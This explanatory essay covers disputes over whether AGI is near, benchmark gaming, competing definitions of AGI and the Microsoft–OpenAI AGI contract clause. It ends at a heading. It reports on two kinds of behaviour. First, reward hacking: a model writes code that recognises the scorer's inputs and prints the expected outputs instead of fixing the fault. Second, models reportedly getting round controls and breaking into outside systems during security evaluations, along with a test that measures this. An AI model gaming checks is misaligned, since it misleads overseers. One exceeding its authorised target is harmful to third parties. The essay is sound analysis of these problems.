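# Benchmark gaming, definitions of AGI, and whether AGI is near

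## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at or above the human level. People disagree about where that threshold lies, so a claim that AGI has arrived means little without a definition. Developers compare their systems mostly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores have risen fast enough that several technology executives now call AGI close or already here. Critics answer that a score can rise for reasons other than ability. The best-known phrase for this comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft.

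### Nadella's remark

In the February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Nadella that Microsoft's reported AI revenue of $13 billion a year would grow tenfold in about four years at the current rate of growth. He asked what all that machine intelligence would be doing, and whether Microsoft would need AGI to earn so much from it. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was economic growth, and that the industry was getting ahead of itself: "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me." He proposed instead to test for a world economy growing at 10 per cent.

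Nadella objected to companies that announce a milestone and treat the announcement as the achievement. He included his own company, since he said "us". The exchange did not concern any particular test or cheat. In the stricter sense, benchmark gaming is anything that raises a score without equally raising the ability the score is supposed to measure.

Nadella had a second objection, which would hold even if every test were perfect. Near the end, Patel asked whether anything would ever automate all cognitive labour, meaning anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella said that cognitive labour keeps changing. Once software agents sort his email, his work becomes reviewing the three drafts that matter, and if AI learns to do that too, "there will be a third thing". Patel pointed out that horses still have uses, but nobody employs millions of them. Nadella replied that people have valued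 this narrow sort of work for only about 200 years and can come to value other things. That may be so, but it doesn't resolve Patel's worry, because new kinds of work can keep appearing without people doing them.

### The claims that AGI is here or near

The boldest claims came with OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, greeted the release with "welcome to the AGI era", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. He was more careful in a longer statement that appears in UNIAN's Ukrainian news report *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*. He called Astra a universal computer agent and expected that in a few years people would look back on this moment, and this model, as the start of the AGI era. People could come to see it that way even if Astra itself fell short of AGI.

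Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X, in reply to the launch, that "AGI has arrived." The rest of his post, reproduced in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, is mostly about hardware. He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were about to come online. He gave no definition of AGI and cited no result. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Shortly before the September post, according to TechRadar, he had dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that a conclusion this large needs a clear definition and convincing evidence that the system meets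 it. He is plainly right, at least about Huang's post.

Both men gain if customers and investors believe them. OpenAI sells Astra by subscription and by the token, the small unit of text that models process. Nvidia took in $96 billion in the quarter it reported in August 2026, and UNIAN reports that $89 billion of that came from data centres.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has mostly made forecasts. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he avoided the term AGI and wrote about "powerful AI", meaning roughly a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

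Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", addressed a different question, how fast AI should advance. *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing* (Raj, 2026) quotes the essay's central demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One of Amodei's concerns was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. Anthropic's interest here is mixed, because a warning that models are becoming dangerously capable also advertises them, but a slowdown would reduce Anthropic's sales as well as its rivals'.

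### Microsoft's several views

It would be convenient to set Microsoft down as the sceptic. But Microsoft rents out computing power, has rights to OpenAI's models and trains models of its own, and its leaders have said different things at different times. (When Nadella made his "benchmark hacking" remark, the company also had a contract with OpenAI in which a declaration of AGI carried consequences.)

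In his second interview with Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* (November 2025), Nadella started from the idea that AI might be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, then called the present "early innings" and described AI as a tool, a "cognitive amplifier". He also promised a world-class superintelligence team to prepare for "the next five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" still needed to reach superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Patel suggested that Nadella expected slow progress in the short term but thought the believers in AGI would be right eventually. Nadella did not dispute this description and talked about how to budget for research computing.

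The Effective Altruism Forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* interprets the two interviews together as disbelief in AGI any time soon. It relies mainly on a passage where Nadella doubts that one model will ever do every job in the economy. A commenter replied that people are general intelligences too, and that even if we could copy people like software, we probably wouldn't fill every job with copies of one clever person. The commenter's argument is more convincing, because the passage is about how many suppliers a market will support. Nadella's remark about the missing breakthroughs is stronger evidence that he thought the goal was some way off, though he gave no date and was talking about superintelligence.

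In the same interview, Nadella was asked whether he believed the AI labs' projections of $100 billion in revenue by 2027 or 2028. He replied sympathetically that an independent lab has to raise money to pay for computing: "They have to put some numbers out there". He was talking about revenue, but a forecast of AGI can also help a company attract investors.

His vocabulary changed during 2026. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he wrote on X that superintelligence is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and stays under human control. In the same post, according to The Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology. By October his annual letter to shareholders, quoted in The Tribune's *Microsoft working to reduce AI costs, expand ecosystem as global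 adoption rises*, described "Super Intelligence" as moving "from experimentation to broad adoption". Taken literally, that would mean customers were already adopting a technology that had needed at least five breakthroughs eleven months earlier. But the letter also discussed subjects such as the cost of tokens and 30 million paid seats for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which suggests that the phrase had become a label for current AI products.

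Then, in November, at a round table after his keynote at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference, Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who takes the coming of AGI very seriously. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes The Verge's report at length, and the extract shows how narrow his statement was. He said he was AGI-pilled "at an economy level" and asked how politics and the economy would be organised around AGI. He had been taking questions about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's. He argued that if one model learned everything that firms and their employees know, the firms would have no role left, and that nobody could win an election in an economy with capital and no labour.

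This is a smaller change of view than it sounds. He gave no date and did not say that any system qualifies. He had also raised the same worry before, telling Patel in February 2025 that a democracy cannot function if capital earns a return and labour does not. His position also suits Microsoft. He recommends many models with no single winner, and Infobae's *Satya Nadella advirtió que un solo modelo de IA podría dominar* (2026) observes that this matches what Microsoft was selling at the conference, which was tools for customers to choose among models and run their own.

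Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has been more willing to name dates. In December 2024 he told The Verge that AGI could not be achieved on Nvidia's newest hardware but was plausible within two to five hardware generations. At 18 to 24 months a generation, that could mean up to ten years, and he stressed how uncertain he was. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks that white-collar workers do at a computer within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest. The first forecast is about AGI and the second is about office work, so the second is not simply a revision of the first, though it does suggest that he came to expect faster progress. He has the most direct stake of anyone at Microsoft, because he runs the group that builds its models.

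### What goes into a score

Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 faulty computer programs, and a model's score is the share it repairs. The scorer determines whether a repair counts. Here it might be a script that runs each repaired program on a list of inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. For essays, it could be a person or another model. The harness is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory during the test. If the harness lets the model run a program before submitting the repair, the model will fix more faults than it would otherwise. The same model can therefore get widely different scores under different harnesses, even if nobody cheats.

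In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A written driving test can have fair questions and accurate marking and still be a poor measure of driving. The same problem applies to the scores OpenAI reported when it launched Astra: 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles; and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software. Even if nobody gamed these tests, anyone who infers general intelligence from the scores needs an argument that such tests cover the range of things people can do.

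Competition can make benchmark scores less informative, an effect described by Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a call centre ranks its staff by calls per hour, some will start hanging up on difficult customers. The count rises, but the manager can infer less from it about the service. AI developers are under considerable pressure to score well on popular benchmarks because they know that buyers and investors compare the results.

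A benchmark score can fail to reflect a model's ability in four main ways. One is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data. This can happen without bad intent, for example when someone posts the solutions on a forum and a developer's program later collects the forum along with the rest of the web.

Targeted training uses questions of the same type as a benchmark's, but not the benchmark questions themselves. For example, a developer might generate 50,000 puzzles in the style of a well-known puzzle test and train a model on those. This is the hardest route to judge because practice also builds skill, just as a pupil who works through old exam papers learns some algebra. To the extent that the gain carries over to problems of another form, the training has raised ability and the higher score is deserved.

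Selective reporting happens after the tests have been run. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a 70 per cent chance of getting any one question right. On a test of 100 questions, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100} \approx 0.046$, or 4.6 points. The best of the ten scores will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who publishes only that score will typically report about 77 per cent for a model whose true rate is 70. Choosing the harness that gives the highest score, or leaving out benchmarks with poor results, has a similar effect.

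The remaining route is exploiting the scorer, which means getting credit without doing the task. In the program-repair example, a model could leave the fault in place and write code that recognises the scorer's inputs and prints the expected outputs. A model can do this without instruction from its developer if training has rewarded passing the check. Engineers call this reward hacking. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) reports that Nadella discussed it in an interview on the All-In podcast on 15 September 2026. He said that an agent that breaks into a system to finish its task is showing a defect, like a database fault that loses data, and that the only choice is to stop and fix it. He also called for independent third-party testing.

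OpenAI built a test of this tendency after its models got round controls during internal security evaluations in July 2026 and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to the company's figures in The Tribune, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test and produced the figures itself, so they are open to the same questions as any other score.

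### Three claims that run together

People arguing about AGI often switch between three claims without distinguishing them: that AGI is here, that it is near, and that benchmark scores prove one or the other. Huang makes the first claim in a post, and Amodei's forecasts are examples of the second. Nadella mostly disputes the third, although people often cite his remark as if it settled the other two.

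The difference matters because of what evidence of gaming can do. Let $H$ be the claim that AGI is near, on some agreed definition, and $E$ a very high score. Bayes' rule gives the odds on $H$ once the score is known:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

Take someone who starts at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose such a score would turn up 90 per cent of the time if AGI were near and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. The score multiplies the odds by three, and the probability rises to about 43 per cent. Now suppose that this person learns that gaming would have produced the score 90 per cent of the time either way. The multiplier falls to one, and the probability goes back to 20 per cent. It does not go to zero, or even below where it started. (The numbers are invented; only the direction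 matters.)

Proof of gaming might count a little against a developer's system, because a developer that cannot reach a score honestly has more reason to game it. The effect is probably small, because developers with strong systems face the same competition and temptation. Showing that AGI is absent or far off requires other evidence, such as ordinary tasks that the systems keep failing.

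## How AGI is defined, and what each definition counts as evidence

The definition of AGI determines whether failing an ordinary task counts against it, or a high score counts for it. Mark Gubrud gave an early definition in a 1997 paper on military technology, and a small group of researchers later took up the term. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 Scientific American article, Musser describes them as people who kept trying to build thinking machines after most of their field had lost interest. One of them, Ben Goertzel, expected machines to reach the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point", and keep improving.

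AI companies have since made it a goal, though they define that goal differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares their definitions. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has written that people often see AGI as the point where AI can match human performance at all tasks. Google DeepMind's definition requires human-level performance at most cognitive tasks, while OpenAI's requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. All three leave open which people set the standard. Fletcher and Khan point out that it could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average.

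Researchers' definitions of AGI fall into four groups: those based on achieving goals, learning efficiently, matching the breadth of human ability, and doing paid work.

### Achieving goals in any environment

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter condensed 70 existing definitions of intelligence into one sentence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote it: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into a formula:

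$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with total rewards capped at 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
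- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight, since each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose there were only two environments, one 10 bits long and the other 12. An agent that collects 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores $0.9/1024 + 0.1/4096$, or about 0.0009. An agent with those results swapped scores about 0.0003, because its good result comes in the environment with a quarter of the weight.

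Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the deeper obstacle is $K$. Proving that a 12-bit program is the shortest one for some environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those keep running without showing whether they will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs stop. Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation of $\Upsilon$ in 2011 that samples short random programs and tests agents on them.

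Another difficulty, similar to gaming, is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of language gives it nearly the highest possible score. Whoever chooses the language can therefore decide which agent wins. A benchmark company has the same power on a smaller scale when it chooses which tasks to include.

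Dhar and colleagues keep the idea of breadth and drop program length. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a distribution of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of drawing each task. Anyone can estimate this quantity by sampling tasks once somebody has chosen $Q$, so the definition now depends on a judgement about the task list instead of the programming language.

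They also note that two models with the same average can behave very differently, since one may fail only at hard tasks and the other only at trivial ones. So they add a second measure, which is high when a model succeeds at easy tasks and fails consistently above some level of difficulty. Even a weak model can score very well on it. This fits what Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. In his sense, AGI arrived years ago. $\Upsilon$ can't be used to check this, because it ranks agents without defining a human level.

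### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can get a system to almost any level at a fixed task with enough training data or hand-written knowledge. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

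He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. His full formula averages over many tasks and ways of training. For a single task its core is a fraction:

$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

$GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, the part of the solution that the training examples leave the system to work out. $P$ stands for the priors, what the system knew about the task at the start, and $E$ for the relevant information it picked up in training. Take two programs that reach the same standard at a new card game, both with $GD = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$. The first needed little practice, so its $E$ is 0.1 and its result is $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. The second needed a great deal, so its $E$ is 0.9 and its result is 0.5. A benchmark that recorded only how well they play would rate them equal. (The numbers are invented. Chollet measures these quantities by program length too, so no one can calculate them exactly.)

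Counting a language model's reading of the web as priors ($P$) instead of experience ($E$) doesn't change the result, because both are in the denominator. Someone might argue for counting it that way on the grounds that the reading does for the model what evolution did for people, and so isn't practice.

Under this definition, a high score is weak evidence unless we know how the system was prepared for the test, and AI companies seldom publish their training data. The best available evidence is performance on tasks that nobody could have prepared for, which is what Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to be. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than a person despite having read far less.

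Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, is a sensible one and matters most for work that keeps changing. An employer who needs the accounts done may not care whether the system learned bookkeeping from ten examples or ten million, until the tax rules change and there are no examples yet. A forecast of automation may be wrong about such work if it relies on scores from a task that stays the same.

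### Matching the breadth of human ability

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed classifying AI systems by whether they are narrow or general and by how well they perform compared with people. An "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues classified the Go program AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso and ChatGPT as "emerging AGI".

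The grid allows for degrees of AGI. It requires a general system to be able to learn new skills, but not to do physical work. Fletcher and Khan object that it does not specify which tasks count or how to sample them. A later Google DeepMind framework, from 2026, partly answers this objection. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and compares a system's result on each with the spread of results among ordinary adults.

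Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supply the most detailed checklist. Their yardstick is a well-educated adult: to count as AGI, a system must have at least that person's range of mental abilities and be at least as good at each. For the list of abilities they turned to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on human test results. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. The theory gives them ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, so a system with 100 points is AGI. They published these scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

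| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that gives an integral a stated value | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
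| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Name many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Under this definition, GPT-5 already gets full marks in mathematics, because the standard is what an educated adult can do, and it goes no further than calculus. A later model that solved a famous open problem would score no higher in mathematics. Most of the points GPT-5 loses are for things people do without effort, such as remembering what somebody told them yesterday.

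Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide some of these gaps with workarounds. A model with no lasting memory can reread a huge transcript before each reply, and one that invents facts can search the web first. They argue that these "capability contortions" break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That may be right, but the argument depends heavily on the distinction between a model and its harness. If a separate memory program lets the system remember the shopping list every time, it isn't obvious why a user should care where the list is stored.

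*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the use of a fixed list highly on breadth because psychologists specified the ten domains in advance. They drew up the list for another purpose, and a developer cannot pass by excelling in a favourable few domains. The framework also notes that covering many domains is different from coping with new conditions, which was Chollet's concern. It separates the theory, which is older than the dispute over AGI, from the later choices about how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and the theory's good reputation doesn't carry over to those choices.

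The weights are debatable. Hearing counts for as much as mathematics, and a deaf professor would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable and that a full score would describe an unusually accomplished adult. They also let anyone grade the tasks by hand. This avoids dependence on one fixed dataset that a developer can train on, but two honest graders may arrive at different totals, and a company has an incentive to grade its own model generously. They advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or write similar new ones to guard against contamination and targeted training.

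### One profile, two verdicts

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published by AI Frontiers, two of the people behind this definition describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. This treats its 57 points as a measure of progress towards AGI, which depends on adding the scores for the ten abilities together. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) shows why this is odd, using the example of a system that scores 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing memories. Its speed still earns nine points towards general intelligence, although it can't retain anything from one session to the next.

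Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way to combine the scores. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores on $n$ abilities, each from 0 to 100. The generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number $p$ controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When $p = 1$, the result is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. Two abilities scored 90 and 10 have an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18.

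Fourati doesn't want to choose one value of $p$, so he averages over the whole range from $-1$ to 1:

$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

As percentages, GPT-5's scores in the table are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and their arithmetic mean is 57. Fourati's figures start from 58, a point higher than the total Hendrycks and colleagues now give. He gets 50 at $p = 0.5$, 16 for the geometric mean and 0 for the harmonic mean. The coherence score is 24. The same test results therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to the target by the arithmetic mean, but less than a quarter of the way by the coherence score.

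The lower number depends heavily on the size of the tiny constant that Fourati substitutes for each zero score. Without that substitution, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0, because the scores are multiplied together. If we replace the zero for memory storage with 1 per cent, which is still a very low score, the geometric mean of the profile in the table rises to about 39 and the coherence score to about 36, even though the model hasn't changed.

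Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a hard puzzle benchmark. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests don't share a scale, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different match.

His argument is stronger when he considers a hypothetical successor whose only improvement is in memory storage, from 0 to 30 per cent. On the profile in the table, that adds three points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from about 15 to 54. A measure should behave this way if a missing ability really does cripple the whole system. But it also means that developers can raise the coherence score most easily with a little training targeted at a few easy tests in the worst category, whereas a point gained in any category adds the same amount to the arithmetic mean.

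Neither total is very informative without the profile, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile. They give the example of a system with 90 points and no memory storage, which they say would suffer from a kind of amnesia.

### Doing paid work

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The evidence would be work that somebody is willing to pay for. The definition doesn't depend on a psychological theory or on how the system learned.

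"Most" in the charter could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages people earn from them. The charter also does not exclude physical work, so a strict reader could require robots that lay bricks and care for the sick. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate name, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a test described by Fletcher and Khan, in which an AI agent passes for a job if an employer hires it for that job without being told that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

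The kind of work that is economically valuable also changes. When a machine can do a task for almost nothing, the price of the task falls, and other work soon becomes the valuable work. Nadella made much the same point about his email. Products that nobody thinks of as intelligent can also make money, and Hendrycks and colleagues give the iPhone as an example.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

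A version of this definition had legal force for nearly seven years. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and the contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract describes AGI in nearly the same words as the charter. Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). In its announcement at the time, OpenAI referred to licensing "pre-AGI technologies".

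The two companies therefore had opposite interests. A declaration of AGI would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology for itself, while Microsoft would have lost access to it after paying for the early research. The charter's definition was loose enough that they could easily disagree about whether it had been met.

In December 2024 The Information reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that a 2023 agreement had defined AGI in financial terms. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), which describes planning documents from early 2023, makes the likely purpose of this definition clearer. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and was aiming for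 a return of $92 billion. The threshold protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could hardly declare AGI before its backers could expect their money, and it gave OpenAI a reason to pursue profits first.

The reported wording referred to the ability to make profits, so it isn't clear whether a forecast would have been enough. Fletcher and Khan add that such a threshold can encourage companies to delay claiming AGI or to be vague about what their systems can do.

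This was the situation when Nadella dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in February 2025. His argument doesn't depend on the contract, but he had a commercial reason to dislike such declarations, especially from OpenAI.

Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, but did not say what standard the panel would use. The new terms also made a declaration much less risky for Microsoft, which would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft also held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion, so it would profit from a breakthrough at OpenAI.

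A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to programmers through its Azure cloud service, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was due to end in 2030 anyway. The agreement's wording suggests that a declaration would also have lifted the limits on how much computing power Microsoft could use to pursue AGI with OpenAI's technology.

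On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later they removed most of the terms that depended on them. Under the new terms, which Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC's source, gives the rate as 20 per cent, and GeekWire, citing The Information, gives the cap as $38 billion. Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company.

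Willison concludes, "as far as I can tell", that the clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this. It is not explicit in the published terms, but under them a declaration of AGI would not change any payment or licence. Microsoft appears to have lost nothing when OpenAI's president welcomed the world to "the AGI era" that September. A year earlier, the same statement might have sent both companies to a panel of experts.

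This history is a fair test of whether AGI can serve as a legal trigger, because both companies were well advised and had billions at stake. They first defined AGI in words, then by a sum of money, and then left the decision to experts. They finally settled on dates and a cap, which anyone can check.

### Whether to drop the term

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that the shared term makes scientists and funders appear to have one goal when they have several. They say it also encourages poor science, because no experiment can show that a field is nearing an unspecified target. In their view, it also presents political choices as technical ones, because which human abilities are worth copying, and for whose benefit, are questions about values. People outside the field have had little say in those questions. They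 want researchers to name more specific goals, pursue a variety of them and include more people in choosing them.

In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that knowing AGI had been reached would not help anyone decide what to do next. Nobody present at the first nuclear explosion could miss it, and its military meaning was plain. They see no comparable moment for AGI, because a new ability affects the economy only after firms have built products around it and reorganised their work, which can take decades. Declaring AGI on the basis of what a system can do would therefore reveal little about its effects, and if we define AGI by those effects, we will recognise it only long afterwards.

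The usual defence of a vague term like AGI is that people can still tell whether they are getting closer to it. A driver can tell whether the car is heading for the north of England without knowing exactly where the north begins. The two ways of scoring GPT-5's profile support this. They give very different distances to AGI, but both put GPT-5 well ahead of GPT-4, by 57 to 27 on the arithmetic mean and by 24 to 7 on the coherence score. Morris and colleagues chose levels over a single threshold for a similar reason. In AI Frontiers, two contributors to the Hendrycks definition say that it need not capture exactly what other people mean by AGI. They see a precise specification as the start of a debate in which everyone is discussing the same thing.

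The defence works as long as the definitions agree on what counts as progress towards AGI, but they can disagree. Doubling a model's training data, for example, may increase its breadth and economic value while making it a less efficient learner by Chollet's standard. The word "AGI" is good enough for describing a broad trend, but people who write a contract or a law, or claim that AGI has arrived, need to say which ability they mean and how they would check it.

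They also need to know how a developer could fake the evidence, deliberately or not, and this differs from one definition to the next.

| Definition | What would count as evidence | How gaming could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals across environments | Success in a large random sample of unrelated environments | Selective reporting: choosing the programming language or the sample that favours one system |
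| Chollet: efficiency in learning new skills | Quick mastery of tasks that are new to the system and its developer | Contamination, or targeted training on similar tasks, which makes practice look like quick learning |
| Morris and colleagues: levels of performance and generality | Results at or above a stated percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks | Selective reporting: leaving out weak tasks or comparing the system with weak human performers |
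| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities | A profile with full marks in every row, on freshly worded questions | Targeted training on the weakest rows; lenient grading by hand |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Paid work of many kinds, done without supervision and better than people do it | Targeted training on sample job tasks; exploiting a scorer that checks only part of the job |
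| The reported 2023 contract: about $100 billion in profit | Audited accounts, or a credible forecast of profits | Exploiting the scorer through accounting choices or optimistic forecasts |

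## Retesting models on fresh questions

Contamination is the easiest kind of gaming for outsiders to measure, because they don't need to see the training data. A researcher writes new questions of the same type and difficulty as those in a public benchmark, tests the same models on both sets, and treats any drop on the new questions as inflation in the public score. A model that learned the skill should score about the same on both sets, but one that relied on remembered answers will do worse on the new questions.

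Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of 1,000 public questions right and 84 per cent of 1,000 fresh ones. The gap is 6 points, but other questions would have given slightly different scores, so the gap has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1000} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 points. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap four times that size, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the inflation runs from about 3 to 9 points. With only 100 questions in each set, the standard error would be 4.7 points and the same gap would prove little.

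This calculation assumes that the two sets are equally hard. If the fresh questions are harder, even a model with clean training data will score lower on them. The reliability of a retest therefore depends on how well its author ruled out a difference in difficulty.

### Grade-school arithmetic

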